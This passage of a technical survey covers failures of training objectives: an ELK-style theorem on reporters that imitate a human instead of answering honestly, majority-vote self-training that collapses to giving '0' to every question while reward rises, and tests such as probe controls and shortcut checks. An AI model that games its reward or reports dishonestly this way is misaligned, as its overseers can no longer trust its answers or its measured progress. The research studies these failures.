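This is goal misgeneralisation in question answering, the same kind of failure as when the agent ran past the coin. The theorem shows that the bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

The theorem depends mainly on the assumption of indifference in step 3, which means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce either system. It follows almost immediately that they can't be certain of getting the honest one. The preprint's abstract makes the broader claim that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee honesty. But a learning algorithm may favour some solutions over others even when the feedback is identical. If someone could show that it favours honest reporters, the theorem would no longer apply.

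Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a counterexample to rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes inside the predictor. A human simulator that uses only the video would score poorly. But a reporter could use the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the situations that a person would consider compatible with the video. Its answers would then vary enough to earn the reward without reporting what the predictor represents.

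Another option is to use methods that draw on a model's activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest interpretability tools as a source of feedback. Their theorem does not cover CCS, which has no evaluator, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that the CCS loss can't identify the truth either. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables. Without this assumption, the problem could be harder, because a question might refer to something that has no counterpart in the system's model of the world, and it may then be unclear what an honest answer would be.

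## Self-training on majority answers

Other researchers use agreement as a reward to train the language model, whereas a truth probe leaves it unchanged. A program asks the model the same question several times, treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the samples that gave it. The proxy objective is agreement with the majority, and the intended target is the right answer. A model that answers "0" to every question also earns full reward, much as an encoder that maps every input to the same vector has zero loss in latent prediction.

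### Five votes out of eight

Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of questions without answers.
2. Sample several solutions to each question from the current model.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its final answer is the most common one for that question, and 0 otherwise.
4. Make solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose a model is asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 10. In eight samples, it answers 55 five times, 45 twice and 50 once. The average reward is 0.625, so training makes each right solution more likely, with a weight of 0.375, and each wrong one less likely, with a weight of 0.625. True labels would have the same effect, because the majority answer is correct.

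Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, the model gives the tempting answer, 10 cents, in five samples and the right answer, 5 cents, in three. Because the reward depends only on agreement with the majority, training pushes each wrong solution up by 0.375 and each right one down by 0.625. With true labels, it would push each right solution up by 0.625 and each wrong one down by 0.375.

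The method can work because wrong answers are often scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time, the right answer wins a vote among 32 samples more than 90% of the time. Training then makes single answers more like the result of the vote. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured this effect with Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model. After 20 steps of majority-vote training, its single-sample accuracy on a standard set of 500 maths problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points, while the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples had risen by only 2.6 points.

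### Early gains, then one answer for everything

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the maths-specialised model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with 32 samples per question. They used three training sets and tested the model on problems from two other sources, the American school competitions AIME (2024 and 2025) and AMC.

At its peak, the model was about twice as accurate as before training, whichever set it had trained on. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection or 919 older AIME problems, peak accuracy matched that from training on true labels. With the third set, DAPO, which has 17,398 harder problems, accuracy at first rose about as fast as with true labels. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the level that true labels eventually reached, and then collapsed, while accuracy with true labels kept improving.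 Training on MATH also collapsed after more than two passes through the data.

The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so training was succeeding at its stated objective. The collapsed model produced an almost random string of words, followed by the same final answer to nearly every question.

In other cases, the reasoning stays sensible and only the final answer collapses. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model improved for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. At step 846, one question asked how to prepare a sugar solution, and the model correctly calculated 68.4 grams of sucrose. Another asked for the top speed of a wheel driven by a torque $\tau_0$ against friction, and the model derived the correct formula, $\tau_0/k$. It still gave 0 as the final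 answer to both questions. All the samples agreed on 0, so both solutions received the full reward.

Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialised in maths improved without later collapsing. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did so on both maths and science questions. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse on maths even as its reward rose.

### Does the first majority always win?

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that such training can only strengthen what a model already prefers. Fully optimising the model against one vote would change the probability of the majority answer from $p$ to $p'$, where

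$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and $\beta$ is the weight of a penalty for moving away from the current model. With $\beta = 1$, three rounds would raise the probability of "10 cents" from 62.5% to 82%, 92% and 97%. Real training takes only a small step after each vote. He and colleagues conclude that the probability still approaches 100% if two assumptions hold: the first majority answer remains the majority answer, and its probability rises at every step.

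A probability that rises at every step could still level off at, say, 80%, so the conclusion also requires that the steps don't shrink too quickly. If the penalty measures distance from the original model instead of the current one, as is common in practice, the probability of the "10 cents" answer levels off at 82% when $\beta = 1$. But Shafayat and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, which is far too weak to stop the rise.

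The assumption of a stable majority is more doubtful. With many samples, the vote is reliable for a given model, but updates from other questions keep changing the model. If every training question kept its first majority answer, the model would end up about as accurate on those questions as its first vote, which is usually better than a single sample. The model can collapse to a constant answer only if some majorities change, since 0 was presumably not the first majority answer to both the sugar question and the wheel question. The theorem therefore explains how a wrong majority becomes fixed, but not why the same answer spreads to unrelated questions.

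He et al. tested whether training entrenches a model's existing answers by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 maths problems. The model's top answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training only made the model more confident. The experiment rewarded confident wording instead of majority answers, so it is stronger evidence of entrenchment under label-free rewards in general than under majority voting.

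Training could nevertheless help on other problems. He and colleagues chose six problems on which the reward mostly favoured wrong answers and trained on each separately. Two problems went from wrong to right in runs that did not train on them. These were the same two that improved when the model trained on them directly, so they were favourable test cases. But the result shows that strengthening a wrong answer to one question can improve the answer to another.

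### Wrong labels that cancel out

Wilson and colleagues base their defence of majority voting mainly on this effect. All questions share the model's parameters, and each training step sums the updates from a whole batch. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, a question's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output for that question. The outcome therefore depends on whether the errors from many wrong labels add up.

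Suppose a batch has 256 questions, and the true label for each would move the parameters by 0.15 units in a useful direction common to all of them, for a total of about 38 units. If 64 labels are wrong and each adds an error of 1 unit, with the errors in directions unrelated to one another, they mostly cancel and total about $\sqrt{64} = 8$ units. If the errors all point the same way, they add up to 64 units, more than the useful movement.

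To test this, Wilson and colleagues scored the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base with different rewards and compared the resulting updates with the update from true labels. A cosine of 1 means that two updates point in the same direction. The estimates correct for sampling noise and can slightly exceed 1.

| Reward | Wrong rewards | Cosine with true-label update |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 0.997 |
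| True labels, about 20% flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.011 |
| True labels, about 20% flipped by response length | 20.4% | 0.287 |
| True labels, about 30% flipped by response length | 31.4% | −0.129 |

The length rule flipped the rewards of the longest right responses and the shortest wrong ones, so its errors were similar on every question. Majority-vote errors were almost as unrelated to one another as random errors. The corrected cosine was also close to 1 for four other models. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority was wrong on 76 questions. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the combined update still made right answers more likely on 82% of them.

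Majority answers also changed on questions not used in training. Before training, the model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of 134 hard test problems. After 20 steps, it was right on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as resampling alone would explain. Only 4.4% of the majority answers that had been right became wrong. This is direct evidence against treating the first majority as permanent, although the theorem concerns the questions used in training.

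The defence explains the early gains better than it addresses the risk of collapse. The training runs lasted about 20 steps, while Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy peak after 400 to 600. Always answering 0 is a shared error, so by Wilson and colleagues' own criterion it would not cancel out. They found that errors from successive steps already accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would. Their comparison of updates also excludes questions on which every sample was wrong, where true labels give no training signal but majority votes often do.

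True labels had an advantage even over the short run. On the 500 maths problems, the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with true labels. Doubling the batch size did not close a similar gap on the hard problems, so errors that cancel within each batch cannot fully explain the gap.

An experiment by Rahman and colleagues suggests that wrong labels do less harm when they stay fixed. They replaced some true labels with the model's most common wrong answer and left these wrong labels unchanged during training. On maths and science, Qwen models still improved with up to 70% of the labels wrong. Llama models on the same subjects, and a Qwen model on graph puzzles, did worse once half were wrong. Majority voting during training adds a further danger because the labels can change along with the model's answers.

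### Training on the test questions

*Test-time reinforcement learning* applies the same procedure to the unlabelled questions on which the model will be tested. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2025 method of this kind, TTRL, which raised the accuracy of a vote among 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% on the 500 maths problems. Shafayat and colleagues found a smaller gain over voting without further training, and larger test sets benefited more.

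Training on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 did not cause collapse. The model came to give the same answer in nearly every sample of a question, but accuracy stayed high, so its answers must still have differed from question to question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a small set limits the damage because learning soon stops. Once all eight samples of a question agree, each reward equals the average of 1, so the rewards no longer change the model. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the samples disagree, and giving the same answer to every question eventually becomes an easy way to make them agree.

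He et al. report that small training sets avoid collapse even when the model's first preferences are all wrong. But the model's answers can still be wrong without collapse. A model trained only on the bat and ball question could settle on the wrong answer, 10 cents, and stay there.

### Stopping early, easier questions and fixed labels

The simplest safeguard is to stop training when accuracy peaks. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, and used their true labels to choose when to stop. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its best at that point. This method needs few labels, but it only preserves the early gains. They also tried to postpone the collapse by tuning the number of samples, the batch size and other settings. Even with the most stable combination, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data.

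Training on easier questions delayed collapse further. Shafayat and colleagues kept the third of DAPO that the starting model most often answered correctly. In a version that needs no labels, they kept the third on which the largest share of the model's answers agreed. Three passes through either subset caused no collapse, and accuracy reached about the level of training with true labels on all of DAPO. Three passes take roughly 1,090 steps at 16 questions per step, about twice as many as accuracy took to peak on the full set. Selecting questions by agreement also keeps those on which the model is confidently wrong.

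Another safeguard is to take all the votes before training and keep the labels fixed. A model that gives the same answer to every question is then rewarded only when that answer matches the stored label. Shafayat and colleagues found that training this way was much more stable than voting with the current model, and about as accurate. Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced far less of the update that true labels would give. The two groups used different models and measured different things, so fixed labels may be both safer over a long run and less useful at each step.

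In *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned that a model could exploit majority voting by answering "0" to every maths problem. They proposed a method, CoVo, whose reward also depends on the working. After each step of a solution, CoVo checks which of the sampled final answers the model considers most likely. A final answer scores higher if the model favours it after more of the steps leading to it. CoVo also measures how late in a solution the model last favoured a different answer, and adds a bonus for varied reasoning.

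On MATH problems, CoVo brought Llama3.2-3B-Instruct to 51.2% accuracy, compared with 51.8% for a standard method using true labels. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, CoVo reached 68.2% and beat two methods that used true labels. Without training, the same model scored 65.4% when given worked examples in the prompt.

CoVo could have penalised the answer of 0 to the sugar question as long as some samples still answered 68.4 grams. Once every sample answers 0, there is no other answer that the working could make more likely. A model that predicted 0 from the first line of every solution would get a perfect consistency score. Always answering 0 therefore remains a solution to the training objective, although it may be harder to reach through training.

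Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3.2-3B on 43,500 maths problems with written-out reasoning before starting majority-vote training. Majority-vote training then improved the model's test results. Fine-tuning on the final solutions alone did not produce this benefit. Further training on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text beforehand made the gains larger. The researchers had kept only reasoning that ended in a correct answer, so this remedy depends on labels at an earlier stage.

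For some tasks, a check outside the model can replace the vote. A program can test whether code runs correctly or whether a proposed integral is right, and its result does not change as the model's answers converge. He et al. report preliminary evidence that training with self-verification, which uses the fact that checking can be easier than solving, continues to improve performance without the usual collapse. The approach requires answers that are easy to check, which rules out many of the questions that lack labels.

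## What a minimal loss proves about the representation

Latent prediction can reach zero loss with one vector per category, and a truth probe can reach it by tracking the number of letters in a question. In both cases the loss has several minima, and only some capture the intended target. A minimal loss guarantees that the target has been recovered only if the target is *identifiable*, meaning that every solution with minimal loss recovers it, up to specified harmless changes. Identifiability depends on assumptions about the data, the views and the encoder.

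### Separate factors and the rotation argument

Some researchers want an encoder to learn a *disentangled* representation, which stores each property of an image, such as an object's size or brightness, in its own coordinate. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled images cannot guarantee a disentangled representation without assumptions about both the model and the data.

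Suppose size $z_1$ and brightness $z_2$ vary independently, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their joint density is

$$p(z_1, z_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(z_1^2 + z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the plane leaves it unchanged. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}$$

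The rotated coordinates $u$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. A program that draws images from $z$ could draw them from $u$ instead by first undoing the rotation, and it would produce the same images equally often, so no collection of images can show which pair is the true one. But changing an object's size alone changes both coordinates of $u$. For example, an object with size 1 and brightness 0 has $u = (0.71, 0.71)$.

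The argument also works for other distributions. One converts each factor to a bell curve, rotates the pair, and converts back. If size and brightness are both spread evenly between 0 and 1, an object with size 0.9 and brightness 0.5 has bell-curve values of 1.28 and 0. A 45-degree rotation makes both values 0.91, and both convert back to 0.82.

The rotation loses no information, and in the Gaussian case a linear probe can undo it. It causes problems when people interpret individual coordinates, as they do with sparse autoencoder latents.

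The theorem covers every possible way of generating images, but real images might have a structure that suits a particular method. Locatello and colleagues looked for such a method by training more than 12,000 models with six objectives on seven data sets. On average, the choice of objective explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Objective and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. Scores that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, did not reliably identify the good models.

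### Mutual information and usefulness

Another possible guarantee is that a good encoder preserves as much information as possible about what two views share. InfoNCE can certify at most $\log N$ of this information. A more basic problem is that mutual information does not change when an encoder transforms its input reversibly, so every reversible encoder preserves all of it. *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues, 2019) gives file compression as an example. A PNG file contains everything in the picture, but a linear classifier would probably do badly on its raw bits.

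"On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning" tests whether maximal mutual information between two views guarantees a useful representation, using the top and bottom halves of handwritten digit images as the views. A linear classifier on the raw pixels of the top half reached about 85% accuracy. With encoders that were reversible by design, accuracy rose during training even though the true mutual information stayed at its maximum throughout. A reversible encoder could also be trained to make classification hard, and it did worse than raw pixels despite keeping the same maximal information.

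Tighter estimates of mutual information did not help either. These methods score how well two representations match with a function called a *critic*, and a more flexible critic allows a tighter lower bound. With one of the two estimators tested, a small neural network critic gave a tighter bound than a simple linear one, but the representations trained with it were barely better than raw pixels, while those trained with the linear critic were clearly better. Tschannen and colleagues also trained two kinds of encoder to reach the same value of the bound. The convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, gave much better representations than a network of fully connected layers, although the two were equally accurate, at about 94%, when trained with labels.

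### Recovering the factors from varied views

Unlike single images, pairs of views contain information about which images lie close together. Zimmermann and colleagues used this in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) to prove that contrastive training can recover the factors that generated the data. *The Loss Is Not Enough* (Zaliaduonis, Putzky and colleagues, 2026) restates the theorem and proves it under slightly weaker conditions.

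Let $z$ be the true factors of an image, which lie on a sphere, and let $h(z)$ be the vector that the encoder gives the image. The factors $\tilde z$ of the matching view follow a distribution centred on $z$, with density proportional to $e^{\kappa z \cdot \tilde z}$. Nearby values are likelier, but every point on the sphere is possible. The argument then has four steps:

1. With unlimited negatives, minimising InfoNCE means bringing the model's distribution, proportional to $e^{h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)/\tau}$, as close as possible to the true one.
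2. If $\kappa = 1/\tau$, the two can be equal, because $h(z) = z$ makes them so. Every encoder with minimal loss must therefore make them equal.
3. The products $h(z)\cdot h(\tilde z)$ and $z \cdot \tilde z$ can then differ only by an amount that depends on $z$. When $\tilde z = z$, both are 1, so this amount is zero.
4. The encoder thus preserves all distances between points, and on a sphere only rotations and reflections do that.

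This is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' result. The theorem allows the same rotation that prevents them from separating the factors. By the theorem's standard, that rotation is harmless because a linear probe can still recover every factor.

Real training breaks most of the assumptions:

| Assumption | What breaks it |
|---|---|
| All combinations of factors are equally common | Some breeds of dog are rare |
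| A view can differ in any factor | Cropping and recolouring never turn a dog into a cat |
| Different factors always give different images | One object hides another |
| The number of negatives is unlimited | A batch holds a few thousand images |
| Training reaches the exact minimum | Training stops after a fixed time |

The second assumption matters most to Zaliaduonis and colleagues. Their *diversity condition* requires that, from almost any starting image, the views can reach every region of the factor space that the data occupy. If views keep some factors $u$ fixed and vary only the others, $v$, they prove that a distorted encoder has a strictly lower loss than any rotation. The distortion shrinks the varying factors slightly and rescales the result to length 1:

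$$h_\lambda(u, v) = \frac{(u, \lambda v)}{\|(u, \lambda v)\|}, \qquad \lambda < 1$$

For example, suppose an image has the factors $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and its matching view has $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, so they share only the first. Their similarity is 0.36. Multiplying the other two factors by $\lambda = 0.9$ and rescaling the vectors to unit length raises the similarity to 0.41, which lowers the loss. The shrinking also spreads the vectors less evenly, which raises the loss. For small changes, the decrease is proportional to the change and the increase to its square, so a small enough distortion always lowers the total loss.

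Zaliaduonis and colleagues simulated this with three coordinates on a sphere and five ways of turning them into data. The table shows the share of variance in the true factors that a linear readout could explain. The "corrected loss" draws the negatives from points that share the fixed factor, and the "matched encoder" has a structure designed to undo the process that generated the data.

| Process | All factors vary | One fixed | One fixed, corrected loss | One fixed, matched encoder |
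|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged coordinates | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| Linear map | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Rotated patches | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Spiral | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Random reversible network | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.60 | none available |

The drop to 0.06 is far larger than the slight distortion in the proof would cause. A more likely explanation is the solution Robinson and colleagues described, in which an encoder uses only a feature that both views share and spreads its values over the whole sphere. The matched encoders show that the right architecture can make up for limited views, but designing them required knowing how the data were generated.

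### Content that views share

Shrinking the varying factors is a failure only if the designers wanted those factors. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) treats discarding them as the goal. It divides the factors into *content*, which is the same in both views, and *style*, which changes. As Zaliaduonis and colleagues summarise the result, contrastive training can then identify the content as a block, meaning that the representation holds the content without the style but may mix the content factors with one another. Unlike the rotation argument, this result allows the factors to depend on each other statistically and causally.

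A guarantee that a minimal loss recovers everything the views share has to restrict the encoder, since an unrestricted encoder could reach the same loss using a single shared feature. The guarantee also covers only what the views share, which may not be what the designers care about. Colour counts as style, not shared content, if training distorts it. The stain and scanner traces on a tissue slide count as content along with the tumour, so an encoder that satisfied the theorem would still retain information that identifies the hospital.

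The division can also fail outright if a crop cuts out the object or a caption doesn't mention it, because the supposed content is then present in only one view.

### Guarantees that ignore the architecture

Other theorems guarantee less than recovery of the factors. They use only properties of the data and the views to bound a later classifier's error in terms of the contrastive loss. Saunshi, Ash and colleagues prove in *Understanding Contrastive Learning Requires Incorporating Inductive Biases* that such bounds can be vacuous. When augmented copies of different inputs never coincide, shuffling an encoder's vectors among the inputs keeps the loss equally low but can make the encoder almost useless for classification. Any bound that covers all encoders must therefore allow an error rate near one half.

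One example uses inputs made of many coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$. The class depends on the first few coordinates, and each view shrinks all the others by a random factor. Shrinking preserves the signs, so an encoder can still identify the exact input from any view.

| Encoder | Contrastive loss | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 100% |
| Shuffled, constructed by hand | 4.939 | 50% |
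| Neural network | 5.039 | 74.1% |
| Neural network with a penalty on large weights | 5.040 | 89.5% |
| Linear | 5.134 | 99.5% |

The trained encoder with the highest loss was the most accurate. Saunshi and colleagues proved a non-vacuous bound for linear encoders. When one coordinate determines the class and the loss is a close relative of InfoNCE, the error is at most $32k$ times the excess over the best linear encoder's loss, where $k$ is the number of coordinates that the views leave unchanged. With $k = 10$, the bound is better than guessing only when the excess is below about 0.0016.

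Real photographs seem close to the case in which the general bounds guarantee nothing. Saunshi and colleagues trained a network to tell which of 5,000 photographs of the same class an altered copy came from, and it was right more than 99.5% of the time. Altered copies of different photographs therefore hardly overlap, which allows solutions with low loss but poor downstream accuracy. Ordinary training with SimCLR's full set of alterations did not find these solutions, and three architectures had similar downstream accuracy at similar loss. Their accuracy differed when the researchers left out alterations such as random cropping.

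The gap was largest when each photograph had a few added pseudorandom pixels that identified it without visibly changing it. A vision transformer and an MLP-Mixer reached a much lower loss than a convolutional network, which builds in more assumptions about images, but their classification accuracy was close to chance. The convolutional network did not use the pixels and classified well, although its loss was far from the minimum.

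HaoChen and Ma (2022) respond in *A Theoretical Study of Inductive Biases in Contrastive Learning* with a theory that includes the architecture. They show that an encoder of limited capacity recovers the groupings in the data that suit its architecture and ignores many others. This also explains how a representation can be useful even when it has far fewer dimensions than the data have groups. The guarantee then depends on whether the designers' categories are among the groupings that suit the architecture.

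### Sets of features that predict themselves

Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, give a comparable result for latent prediction over time. They assume that an anti-collapse term fixes how much information the representation holds, which rules out constant output. Let $Y_t(S)$ be the values at time $t$ of a set of features $S$. They prove that an ideally trained encoder keeps the set

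$$S^* \in \arg\max_{S} \; I\big(Y_t(S);\, Y_{t+1}(S)\big)$$

among all sets that exactly fill the available capacity. The encoder thus keeps the features that, taken together, best predict their own next values.

Suppose an encoder can keep two bits. A traffic light is red or green at random at each step, and a cyclist rides at the next step only if the light is green now. Two shop signs switch between on and off, each with an 85% chance of staying the same at each step. Neither the light nor the cyclist's movement predicts its own next state, while each sign provides 0.39 bits about its own. Ranking the features one by one would therefore select the signs, for a total of 0.78 bits. But the light and the cyclist together provide one bit, because the light determines what the cyclist does next. The encoder with the lowest loss keeps these two features, even though the light itself is unpredictable.

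A fixed background that differs between videos by two bits would score two bits and displace both pairs. Levy and colleagues explain in the same way why Karmann and colleagues' Pong encoder encoded the scoreboard but not the ball. A minimal loss proves that the representation predicts itself well, which is useful for planning only if the representation includes the relevant objects.

The proof assumes that a lower prediction error means less remaining uncertainty, and that training finds the best encoder. In tests on collages of small photographs, with a representation of only three numbers, the light became easier to decode as it became more useful for predicting the pictures. Strengthening the link between one pair of pictures also weakened the representation of another, unchanged pair. Levy and colleagues did not measure how large these effects are in big models trained on natural video.

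### Concepts learned by comparing classes

Zheng, Xie and Zhang (2025), in *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts*, obtain a stronger guarantee by assuming that the class of each example is known. In their example, sharks have the concepts "predator", "sleek body" and "ocean", and turtles have "shell" and "ocean". Their first theorem shows that a model can separate the concepts unique to one class from all the concepts of the other. It can therefore separate "shell" from "predator" and "sleek body", although those two may remain mixed with each other. A further theorem shows that, with enough variety across classes, a model can recover every class-dependent concept separately, up to order and scale.

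The rotation argument fails here because the theorem covers only models with no more links between classes and concepts than the true model has. "Shell" and "predator" are each linked to one class. If a model mixed them into two new coordinates, each coordinate would depend on both classes, so there would be four links instead of two.

The guarantee also requires that the model reproduce the full distribution of the data within each class, which a low contrastive loss does not ensure. The concepts must be independent of one another within each class. Comparison cannot distinguish concepts that always occur in the same classes. If one hospital supplied all the slides of a particular cancer, the traces left by that hospital's scanner would look like another concept of that cancer.

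### Simplicity bias

When a loss has several minima, the training procedure determines which one a network reaches. The usual explanation is *simplicity bias*, the tendency of training to reach simple solutions. Xue and colleagues analysed this bias in a linear model.

Several experiments support the general idea. The shuffled encoder in the example with $+1$ and $-1$ coordinates assigns vectors to inputs without any pattern, and no trained network learned such an encoder. Penalising large weights, one way of favouring simple solutions, raised accuracy from 74.1% to 89.5% with almost no change in loss. Tschannen and colleagues' reversible encoders also improved, although they all preserved the same information. In that case the estimator may have favoured some encoders, so simplicity need not be the reason.

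Simplicity does not always favour the intended target. It helped in the example with coordinates, where the class followed a linear rule, but a photograph's dominant colour is simpler than the object in it. What counts as simple also depends on the network, since the pseudorandom pixels were easy for the transformer to use but apparently not for the convolutional network. Simplicity can predict what training will find only if the measure of it is fixed in advance, because otherwise one can call any result "simple".

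Chance also affects which representation a model learns. Locatello and colleagues gave every model the same architecture, yet about 41% of the variance in disentanglement scores remained among models with the same objective and settings. A preference for simple solutions does not explain why two runs that differ only in their random seed learn different representations.

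## Tests and remedies that apply across methods

Researchers can't tell from a low loss which solution a network has found, so they have to test the trained network itself. In nearly all the cases above, the most common test is the linear probe.

### What a linear probe can certify

If a linear probe does well on new examples, a linear rule can extract the property from the representation. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a nonlinear probe may still find the property when a linear one fails.

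A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. CLIP's vectors, for example, encode which colour belongs to which object, but its matching of images and captions makes little use of this. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) compares two ways of finding directions for three kinds of medical error in a language model's activations. The two sets of directions differed geometrically but identified the errors almost equally well, with 51.2% and 51.5% accuracy, compared with 34.6% for a random control. Accuracy therefore gave no basis for choosing which direction to change to correct the model.

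The probe may also have learned the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed checking this with a control task, which keeps the inputs and the set of possible labels but assigns each word one random label. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose a probe reads a language model's activations to tell whether each word names something living, and scores 0.87. For the control, a program flips a coin once for each word in the vocabulary, so "horse" might always count as "yes" and "daisy" always as "no". These labels have nothing to do with life, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. If the same kind of probe scores 0.80 on the control, its selectivity is

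$$0.87 - 0.80 = 0.07$$

The probe could have reached most of its 0.87 by memorising words, so the score is weak evidence that the representation groups living things together. A smaller probe that scored 0.85 on the real task and 0.55 on the control would be better evidence, despite its lower accuracy.

Hewitt and Liang tested probes for parts of speech on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
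|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large one is far better at memorising. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe for the colours of objects had the right answer among its top ten predictions 82 to 88% of the time in six language models. A control task overturned this result, because the probe scored 88 to 99% on the control.

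Selectivity has weaknesses too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best solution to a control task is pure memorisation, unlike in real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. In the control, it always has the same label. The control score also depends on how easily the representation reveals which word it encodes. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that looked the most selective in other tests got 74.5% on a control task, which would have made it the least selective. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes instead measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded given the representation, which accounts for the effort the probe needs as well as its final accuracy.

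A control can also target one suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will help it solve a task directly. Early states helped more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The control shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as informative as before. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels, so they had learned more than position.

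### A protocol for finding a shortcut

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) trained a small network with labels to tell cats from dogs. Each picture also had four artificial marks: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint grating. Each mark matched the label 95% of the time, independently of the others. The network was 99.2% accurate on ordinary test pictures. Five measurements, taken in order, show how weak this accuracy is as evidence that the network learned to tell cats from dogs by the animals themselves.

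1. **Chance level.** With equal numbers of cats and dogs, guessing gives 50%. With unequal classes, always naming the more common one does better. For unusual scores, one can find the chance level by repeating the test with shuffled labels.
2. **A trivial baseline.** This is a rule that cannot have learned the target. Here, a rule could take a majority vote of the four marks, toss a coin for ties and ignore the animal. It would be right 99.3% of the time, so the network's 99.2% is no evidence that it recognises animals. Text-only models played the same role for captions, and autoencoders with frozen random parts did so for language model features.
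3. **A ceiling on the same data.** When Alavi randomised all four marks during training, the same type of network reached 73.0%. This is roughly what it could learn from the animals alone, so a score of 99.2% must depend on the marks. A ceiling also keeps researchers from blaming a shortcut for a low score that no available method could improve.
4. **An edit that changes only the suspected shortcut.** Reversing one mark usually left accuracy at 93% or more, because the other three outvoted it. A better measure is how far the edit moves the network's scores for the two classes. In a version with eight marks, counting changed predictions revealed no shortcut in three of five runs, while measuring the change in scores revealed all eight.
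5. **Data where shortcut and target disagree.** On the worst combination of marks, accuracy was 0.0%.

The fourth step needs a comparison with harmless edits, because any large edit to a picture can change a network's scores. When Alavi used small pixel changes as the comparison, the test wrongly confirmed 10 of 30 placebo edits, such as replacing a background with another of the same type. Using such placebos as the comparison removed these false positives, though Alavi added this check after seeing the results.

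In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet by editing test photographs. Many of the training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark, so the researchers added a similar watermark to every test photograph. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network trained with labels, fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, and the network became much more likely to predict "carton". The accuracy of a linear probe on MoCo v3, a self-supervised encoder, fell by 20.7 percentage points. A masked autoencoder's accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, but it was a larger network and had further training with labels.

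The fifth step can also work directly on a frozen encoder's distances. Stojnić and colleagues classify each photograph by its nearest neighbours twice, once when photographs of the same class share its JPEG setting and once when photographs of different classes do. The gap in accuracy measures how much compression interferes with recognition, which a probe for the JPEG setting cannot do. Effective rank can warn of collapse before any of these steps. The inductive bias probe is an option when the target is a hidden state instead of a label.

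### Four strategies for prevention

| Strategy | What designers need beforehand | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Alter the data | The identity of the shortcut and an edit that leaves the target alone | Making and checking edits |
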